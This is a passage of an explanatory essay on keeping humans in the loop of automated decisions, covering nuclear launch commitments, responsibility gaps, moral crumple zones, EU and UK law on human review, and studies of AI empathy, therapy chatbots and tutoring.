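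In November 2024 the United States and China accepted this conclusion in principle. Both leaders agreed that they must keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

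Later statements have been broader and less precise. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The outcomes listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) do not include anything about who decides on a nuclear launch. China's account of the meeting affirmed that AI must stay under human control, which Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reads as an echo of the 2024 commitment. She notes that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement or verification, and in her view they are best understood as voluntary measures to build confidence between rivals rather than as arms control.

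Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would include a nuclear launch. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

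On the same day, China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint *Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) reaffirms that nobody can win a nuclear war but does not mention AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that governments have been fairly willing to disavow letting an algorithm decide on a launch, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, so there is no current treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces to which they could add such a promise. The 2024 commitment therefore remains a political statement, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping it.

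The wording also matters, because "human control over the decision" suggests that a person must judge whether to launch, whereas an officer who merely passes on a machine's recommendation could count as "involved". Even the stricter wording covers only the final decision. Lonergan warns of new and possibly destabilising risks as both countries build AI into their military decision-making. If software has already sorted the radar data, judged it to show an attack and ranked the possible responses, a leader with a few minutes and no independent source of information has little chance of catching a mistake.

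## Deciding who must answer for the decision

A family that loses its home after a wrong refusal of housing benefit will want to know who is responsible, however rarely the software makes mistakes. Many people give this as a reason to keep a person in the loop. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some decisions need someone who can give reasons for them, answer questions about them, and accept blame or pay compensation if they are wrong.
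2. A machine cannot do all of this.
3. A person must therefore answer for those decisions.
4. So a person must make them, or at least approve each one.

This argument doesn't establish a standing reason, because its last step doesn't follow from the others. The head of an agency could answer for a letter she never saw, and the caseworker who signed it may have known too little to answer for it.

### Reasons, blame and compensation

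Giving reasons, accepting blame and paying compensation are separate tasks, and one person need not do them all. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four problems. There may be nobody we can fairly blame, nobody who can explain their part in the harm to those affected, no official who can explain the decision to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the harm. An agency that dismisses a caseworker after a scandal has dealt only with blame, and perhaps unfairly. The affected family still has no explanation, and the software may repeat the mistake.

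Software can already explain a refusal and answer questions about it. Its explanations may not match how it reached the result, but they may become more accurate. Even then, a machine could not bear the blame, because nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it. It also owns nothing, so its owner, its maker or an insurer has to pay for any damage. People must therefore bear blame and liability however well software explains its decisions, though it remains an open question which people should.

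### The responsibility gap

We can fairly blame someone only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses these conditions to explain why we usually blame a machine's operator. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows the manual can predict and control the results. If the machine does something the manual rules out, we blame the manufacturer.

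This arrangement can fail when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. Nobody in the building chose that behaviour, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, since nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He argued that if a weapon chose its own targets and committed a war crime, neither the programmer, the commander nor the weapon could fairly be blamed, so using such weapons would be unethical.

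An organisation that uses a machine because it has no experts cannot rely on an expert to check the output and take responsibility for it. Matthias gives the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He rejects expert checking as a general solution, arguing that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. That argument goes too far, since an expert with good software may treat more patients than one without it.

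A better reply is that people can often foresee that a machine will be unpredictable. Philosophers speak of "tracing" responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is still to blame for the crash because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a company that installs a lift that rewrites its own settings knows the lift will sometimes behave unexpectedly. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, though not for the particular delay.

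Some gaps in responsibility may be acceptable. Matthias observes that if a NASA technician loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, we blame nobody and society bears the loss. John Danaher, another philosopher, went further in 2022 and argued that a gap can be welcome when every option is tragic. If two patients need the last ventilator, for example, letting a machine choose could spare a doctor guilt and unfair blame. However, somebody still has to decide how the machine will rank patients, and should be able to defend the ranking. Danaher's argument is also weak for ordinary benefit claims, which usually have a right answer.

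### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it to demand more than a person's presence. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned it into two conditions that a system must meet.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's relevant moral reasons, so that it would act differently if these were different. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had instead learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Michigan's fraud software failed in a similar way because it responded to unanswered questionnaires, when the reason for punishing fraud is that someone meant to deceive.

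*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers of benefit software know that it misreads irregular wages but assume that caseworkers will deal with this. The caseworkers accept that they are responsible but believe the software is reliable. Nobody then meets the tracing condition, because nobody understands both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

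On this account, the person who answers for a decision may be a designer or a commander who never saw the individual case. Accountability therefore doesn't require someone to approve every decision. It does require users to check, before the system runs, whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and it requires designers to make that check possible. If a pilot could have found out that a collision-avoidance system would lock him out but didn't check, he may be to blame for a crash. If the designers gave him no way to find out, they may be responsible instead.

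A person can have meaningful control of a system and still use it badly. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it, which is why we can blame her. People can also disagree about whose reasons the system should track. For example, a minister may want to reduce spending while a caseworker wants to pay everyone who qualifies. The concept of meaningful control remains vague and contested in law, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025).

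### How a nominal overseer protects the institution

Organisations can instead give responsibility to someone who has little control or knowledge, and who then takes the blame when the system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish finds a similar pattern in coverage of the Air France 447 crash.

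In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As Chiodo and colleagues recount, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly misclassified her, because Uber had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. It warned the safety driver with only 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Yet only the driver faced criminal liability. She was partly to blame, since she had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone. But that doesn't excuse the company, which had relied on her constant attention to keep pedestrians safe.

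Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the resulting lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had worked on the case for months before the press reported it. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. Her evidence concerns public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, so it can't show how often courts wrongly blame operators.

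Chiodo and colleagues sort the causes of such failures into five groups: the software, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. They apply the scheme to the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, where the alarm system did not use AI. The alarm sent the message "fire" without an exact location. In France, such alarms do not alert the fire brigade automatically, so the employee on duty, who was unsupervised and on his third day in the job, had to send a guard on a six-minute climb to check. The guard went to the wrong attic, and the employee then phoned his manager instead of the brigade. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the brigade. The employee made a mistake, but other people had designed a process in which one mistake could be disastrous.

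The likely failures depend on what the person can do. Someone who can only accept or stop the machine's output is especially prone to fatigue and automation bias. Someone who makes a single choice at the end depends heavily on what the screen shows. Someone who works back and forth with the machine has the most influence, but it may be impossible to establish afterwards which contribution caused an error. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off between influence and traceability unavoidable. Blame is easiest to assign when a person only signs at the end, which is often when they had the least influence. An organisation that wants a named person to answer for every decision may therefore choose a design that gives that person little influence over the outcome.

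### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments have often made human oversight a condition of using algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

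Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by having a person approve them without real review. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The policies that call for meaningful input do not define it, and some measures they recommend may backfire. Explanations, for example, can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

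He also argues that requiring a reviewer makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing, so courts would have no reason to use it.

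In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors had put an unreliable system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

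But Green cites evidence that oversight can work. In one study, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In experiments, people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

Green's remedy is to make the institution justify the system. Before an agency used an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the use was appropriate. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It could let a trustworthy algorithm make routine decisions largely alone, but it could not use an untrustworthy one for decisions that need a lot of judgement. In mixed cases, people would decide alone unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm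 helped them. The agency would also have to show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people could provide the oversight it planned.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Requiring approval would draw attention to whether the agency should have adopted the algorithm at all, and make it harder for leaders to blame their staff.

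However, institutions act through people. A council that approves benefit software knows nothing about the family that later receives a wrong refusal, and some official has to explain and correct it. A collective vote can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels it. These are good reasons to name individuals, but the caseworker should not be the only one. The agency could record who approved the software, who tested it, who can suspend it and who reopens cases, and give each of them enough information and authority to answer for their part.

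### Who pays

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a company may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even without proof that anyone was at fault. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that enter the market from 9 December 2026. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it could help a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, but not a family whose only loss is the money it should have received in benefits.

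The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that citizens' groups thought the proposal left claimants with too heavy a burden of proof. The proposal also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to claim they had a human in the loop. The withdrawal removed that incentive, but also whatever help the directive would have given claimants. Claims based on fault still depend mainly on national law.

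Courts can sometimes hold several parties liable without identifying a single culprit. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable for a share of the damages based on the exposure it had caused. Parliament soon changed the rule for this cancer so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one employer. Courts could adapt either rule for accidents to which a developer, an employer and an operator all contributed.

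### Before signing

Anyone about to approve a machine's decision can ask three questions:

- *Could I have known?* A caseworker needs enough information, training and time to notice that the decision is wrong.
- *Could I have refused?* She needs the authority to change or stop the decision, and a realistic chance to use it before the harm occurs.
- *Would refusing have cost me?* A missed target, a reprimand or an hour of extra paperwork can make a formal power to refuse almost useless.

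A reviewer can't fairly be blamed for an error if she could not have known the decision was wrong or could not have refused to sign it. She may still share responsibility if she realised she was in that position and kept signing without telling anyone. If her managers made it very hard for her to refuse, much of the responsibility is theirs.

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for systems that seem to involve human judgement but don't. They quote European guidance that a reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision". Even a reviewer who has both may gradually stop using them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports research in which people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at spotting even obvious errors. Several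 signs suggest that a signature means nothing:

- The reviewer sees the machine's conclusion but not the evidence behind it.
- Reviewers approve cases faster than anyone could read them, which is a common complaint about insurers' mass sign-offs.
- Rejecting a recommendation takes a written reason or a manager's permission, while accepting it takes one click.
- Managers measure how many cases each reviewer finishes but not how many errors they find.
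- Reviewers cannot describe a case that they would refuse.
- Reviewers almost never disagree with the machine, and they also miss errors that the organisation has planted as a test.
- The organisation praises the software when it works and blames the reviewer when it fails.

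## Deciding when people are owed a human being

A family refused housing benefit may object that no person considered its case, even if the refusal was correct and someone at the agency is accountable for it. The objection could mean that people affected by a serious decision are owed a human decider. It could also mean that some work consists partly of human contact, so a machine that takes it over delivers something different. People can have one of these concerns without the other. A claimant may want a person to decide her claim even if she doesn't care about contact with officials. A patient may be content for software to choose his treatment but, if the treatment fails, want a doctor to sit with him and explain that.

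### Dignity, a hearing and role-reversibility

In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that the state would be treating the passengers as objects and depriving them of their rights. Critics of automated decisions similarly object that software matches a claimant to a statistical pattern without any awareness that she is a person. This reason for involving a human being would remain even if the software became more accurate, because it still wouldn't be aware of her. But an official who clears 80 files in an afternoon may hardly be aware of her either, so involving a person doesn't guarantee her the respect that the critics want.

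Another argument is that people are owed a hearing. A hearing lets a claimant correct mistakes and explain what the form left out, and people value it even when it can't change the result. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, 179 students received a target for a task. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some afterwards and some not at all. Students who spoke too late to affect the target still thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did, though less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. An organisation could exploit this by offering hearings that can't affect its decisions.

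The experiment doesn't show that the listener has to be human. If claimants want their evidence to count, software that changes its decision in response could satisfy them, but no software could if they want another person to acknowledge what has happened to them.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the term role-reversibility for the idea that those who judge should be open to the same kind of judgement. The idea rests on democratic equality. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant, which affects how she judges and makes the verdict an act of self-government rather than something imposed from outside. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. A machine can't be jailed or evicted, so it fails the condition however accurate it is.

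Role-reversibility fits juries better than most official decisions. A well-paid judge is unlikely to apply for housing benefit, and a shop that refuses a refund isn't governing anyone. The argument also doesn't justify keeping a caseworker who signs whatever the software produces, because she isn't judging. An agency might reply that the people who write its rules also live under them, so roles are reversible at the level of the rules. Whether that is enough depends on how much judgement is left once the rules are fixed, which is a great deal for a jury deciding whether a killing was self-defence and almost none for a clerk adding up payslips.

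### The case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the most thorough case against a general right to a human decider. He considers decisions in which a state grants benefits or uses coercion, such as welfare and bail. He points out that people choose the goals and data of every such automated system, so a right to human involvement means little unless a person exercises judgement after the machine has classified someone. He then rejects four possible grounds for the right.

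The first ground is accuracy. He finds that machines often make fewer errors than people on predictions that either could make. Where they don't, people are entitled to a better method, which need not be a human one.

The second is the interest of the person affected, who may want to take part or to give reasons. Huq responds to the argument from dignity that appearing before a hurried official can be humiliating, because the official may dislike the claimant and a stranger hears about her failings. An impersonal machine might spare her this. He also suspects that the wish for a human listener depends on custom, and that our children may not share it.

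The wish to give reasons is harder to dismiss. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq answers that a right to such help would also let officials overturn correct decisions. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which freed judges to depart from what he describes as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some districts, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He adds that the people who use a right of appeal may be those with money and education rather than those the system has wronged. Where the law lists in advance which facts matter, a claimant's other reasons can't change the outcome.

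The third ground is that a state must act on reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq observes that police stops and many court orders come without reasons, whereas designers build reasons into an algorithm before it runs. On individual treatment, he adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue, and so does a friend who walks past and sees it. Only the friend's belief would have been different if the screen had been another colour. Statistical evidence of wrongdoing resembles the owner's belief because it would be the same whatever the person did, so penalties based on it won't deter anyone. He accepts that this counts against some findings of past misconduct. But most government uses of machine learning are predictions, and a machine can be given evidence about the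 individual.

The fourth ground is the effect on society. Requiring a person for each decision slows the state down and may limit its power. He thinks audits and direct limits on concentrated power would achieve more than individuals asserting their rights one by one.

These replies succeed against a right that covers every decision, but they don't answer some narrower claims. A closed list of relevant facts doesn't help someone like Taylor if a fact on the list is wrong. The reply about dignity concerns how people feel, but someone can be wronged without feeling wronged. Huq also concedes that he cannot fully answer the view that a state's moral authority over its citizens depends on their taking part in its decisions about them. And he would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element, at least until someone can "settle morals by machine". He recognises that this exception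 could cover much of what courts do, and perhaps it could cover many benefit claims too.

He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead of a right to a human one. The machine's decision would have to rest on sound data and respect due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, endorses the idea in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He says eBay's automated dispute tool works so well that customers who use it are more likely to return than those who never have a dispute. Coglianese expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions instead of human ones. However, eBay's customers can shop elsewhere, an option people don't have when they bring a claim to the state.

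Two other critics reach similar conclusions. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that legislators insist on a person most strongly where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in such fields. They may do so partly because a good average record offers little reassurance about rare or irreversible losses. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reviews the aims behind the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to support human agency before, after and above the loop. In a benefits agency, this could mean consulting claimants on the rules, giving them an effective way to contest decisions, and letting an outside body suspend the software.

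### Whether a hearing makes a machine judge seem fair

Experiments can partly test how strong the preference for human deciders is. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the American public to rate the fairness of legal proceedings. They varied separately whether the judge was a person or an AI system, whether the parties had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge reached the decision.

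Other things being equal, participants thought a human judge was fairer than a machine. A hearing and an understandable decision both narrowed the gap, and a machine that offered them could seem about as fair as a human judge who didn't. The human advantage was linked mainly to beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge would be, rather than to warmth or respect. Much of the preference therefore seems to depend on expected performance, and it could change if machines proved more accurate.

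That last comparison is between unequal procedures, since a human judge can hold a hearing too. It is still realistic for an agency that could give each of 50,000 claimants a hearing with a machine but could never afford to give each of them one with a human.

The kind of case also matters. In two experiments by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2022), with 1,822 participants in total, people trusted human judges more than an algorithm and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide, although they recognised that the algorithm would be faster and cheaper. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases, compared with simple or technically complex ones. The participants were only imagining a case, and people who have just lost their home might answer differently. A survey also cannot settle what people are owed, because a procedure can seem fair and still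 be unjust.

### Appeal, opting out and exclusion

Legislators can grant a right to a human decision in several forms. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions and have a person decide instead, and a right to exclude machines from certain kinds of decision. It reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some form of the right.

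*Appeal* is the cheapest option. The agency's software decides every claim, and a caseworker reviews only those that claimants contest. It suits errors that the agency can undo, such as a late payment. It doesn't help people who don't know that they can appeal or that a decision was made. Many of the people whom Michigan's software accused of fraud had never answered its questionnaire, and someone who hasn't seen an accusation can't appeal it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to this kind of appeal.

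An opt-out involves a person only when someone asks for one. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* proposed this "where appropriate". It allows for different preferences, since some claimants would rather not explain their debts to a stranger. But if a human decision takes four months and an automated one takes four minutes, only people with savings can afford to wait for the human.

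*Exclusion* puts a person in the loop for everyone, whether or not they want one. Role-reversibility supports this form for criminal verdicts, because the public, and not only the defendant, has an interest in trial by one's peers. Exclusion is the most expensive form, and the hardest to justify where machines make fewer errors than people.

All three depend on being able to tell a human decision from a machine's, and the ICML paper warns that this will be harder when people and machines make decisions together. A reviewer on appeal who reads the software's summary of the case and accepts its suggested answer has hardly provided a human decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined submissions on AI policy from banks, academics and others. One submission claimed an innate right to a final decision by a human. Another argued that people need human review whenever an AI system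 has assisted, even if a person made the original decision. The paper also raises the possibility of AI reviewing AI. An independent program might well catch more errors than a tired official, so an agency that insists on a human reviewer should be able to explain what else that reviewer provides.

### What European and British law requires

France restricted automated profiling in official decisions in 1978, and a European directive extended the idea in 1995, but Huq finds that neither had much practical effect. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises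 it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21) made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person nominally approve decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that the lenders who used its scores made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having an employee approve the lender's decisions doesn't change this if the employee nearly always follows the score. The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even when people don't invoke it.

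Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that assess claims for essential public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and be able to disregard or reverse its output or stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026, but most companies now have until December 2027, according to *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026).

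The two articles require different things because they protect people in different ways. Article 22 protects a particular person from a decision that no human made, so lawyers widely read it as requiring a person in the loop. Article 14 is meant to reduce a system's risks to everyone it affects. Baum and Laux read it as requiring someone outside the decision process who is prepared and able to correct it.

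Suppose a benefits agency has an excellent supervisor who watches the software and can halt it at any time. That may satisfy Article 14, but a family whose letter she never looked at has still received a solely automated decision. Having a caseworker weigh every claim instead should satisfy Article 22, but a caseworker who sees one file at a time may never notice that the software misreads irregular wages for thousands of people. An agency in the EU may therefore need both a supervisor and caseworkers, unless national law authorises it to decide automatically. Article 14 itself requires a person in the loop in one case, remote identification from faces or other bodily features, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

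The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most solely automated decisions, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act and the government's wider approach had "decimated" people's protections, Computer Weekly reported.

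Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, explains that human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated under these rules, and that organisations may also have to provide it. The UK's data protection regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers, it found that many were probably making solely automated hiring decisions without realising it. The applicants they rejected would have had little reason to ask for a human reviewer.

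In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the current law. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that the software's output hasn't shaped. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people often don't know when AI affects them. The committee called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. It also recommended a duty to disclose the use of AI and explain its purpose, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The government had two months to reply, but the deadline has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

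### When human contact is part of the service

A benefit payment is worth the same whoever approves it, but the value of comfort may depend on who offers it, because people are consoled partly by the fact that somebody cares. Researchers can test this by showing people the same words and changing only who they believe wrote them.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply written by AI, but some were told that a person had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than understanding alone. People who suspected that the supposed human writer had used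 AI also rated the reply lower. When participants could choose who would respond, those who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a person.

Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht (2025) found that people preferred AI replies to human ones. In four experiments, 556 participants compared replies that AI and humans, including trained crisis responders, had written to people in distress. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which ones came from a machine.

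The two sets of results are compatible. In the first, people judged replies to their own troubles, and the wording was the same under either label. In the second, outsiders judged replies to someone else, and the AI system's wording was different and perhaps better. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) separated the two effects by varying both the real author and the label. AI messages made people feel more heard than human ones did, but the same message made people feel less heard if they believed it came from AI. AI may therefore write a better message than a person would and still not provide what people value in a human one. An organisation could get both benefits by presenting AI messages as human, but it would have to deceive the recipients.

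People sometimes open up more to a machine. In a 2014 study, Gale Lucas and colleagues had participants talk about their health with an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves and showed more sadness than those who believed a person did. Huq cites users of the therapy program Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

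Some of the benefit of therapy may therefore not depend on human contact. In a 2025 trial of a chatbot called Therabot, Michael Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used the chatbot, a larger improvement than in those on the waiting list. Users also reported a bond with the program similar to the one patients report with human therapists. The trial compared the chatbot with no treatment, so it can't show that a therapist adds nothing. But it does show that requiring a therapist could leave people worse off where therapists are scarce.

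Illinois adopted such a rule in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars anyone from offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and note-keeping, but need the client's written consent before using it to record or transcribe sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and it doesn't stop anyone from confiding in a general-purpose chatbot.

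The law puts therapists in the loop for treatment plans and excludes machines from conversations with patients. The state's regulator said the law would protect patients from unqualified AI products and protect therapists' jobs. The first aim depends on how well the products perform, so a chatbot with a strong safety record would weaken the case for it. The second, keeping humans involved to preserve their jobs, is what Crootof and colleagues call the warm-body role. Neither aim amounts to the claim that therapy has to be a relationship between two people, which is the only one of the three justifications that better software could never undermine.

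When people receive bad news, a human decider may contribute little if the contact is poor. In March 2019 a doctor at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, used a video screen on a wheeled robot to tell 78-year-old Ernest Quintana that he was dying. A qualified person had made the judgement and delivered it, but his family were appalled that nobody had come to the bedside. The hospital said the call had followed earlier visits in person. The family might have been less offended if software had chosen the treatment and a doctor had sat beside him.

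Less personal bad news can be easier to take from a machine. Aaron Garvey, TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek found in *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human* (2022) that customers who received a worse offer than they expected were more satisfied, and more likely to accept it, if it came from an AI agent. These customers attributed fewer selfish intentions to the machine than to a person. When the offer was better than expected, customers preferred a person. An organisation therefore doesn't need a person to deliver every refusal, but it should recognise that using a machine can also make people less inclined to challenge a bad deal.

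Teaching combines instruction with a relationship. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students take one lesson in an active class and another at home with an AI tutor that the researchers had designed on the same teaching principles. The students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The case for a human teacher in this kind of instruction depends on the teacher getting better results, and that case is weakening. But the study covered two lessons for motivated undergraduates. A seven-year-old may work at her reading because her teacher will be pleased, and schools exist partly to teach children how to get along with other people. Even a tutoring program that could motivate her and teach her those social skills would not give her an adult who knows her.

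The same issue arises in the care of elderly people who may be unable to say what they prefer. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied PARO, a robotic seal that responds to touch and sound, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes gave residents the seal for 15 minutes three times a week, some gave them the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest continued usual care. On video, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care. The working seal held residents' attention better than the switched-off one but had few other advantages, so much of the benefit may have come from having something soft to hold. The researchers added the seals to existing care, so a home that used them to replace staff visits could not rely on these results.

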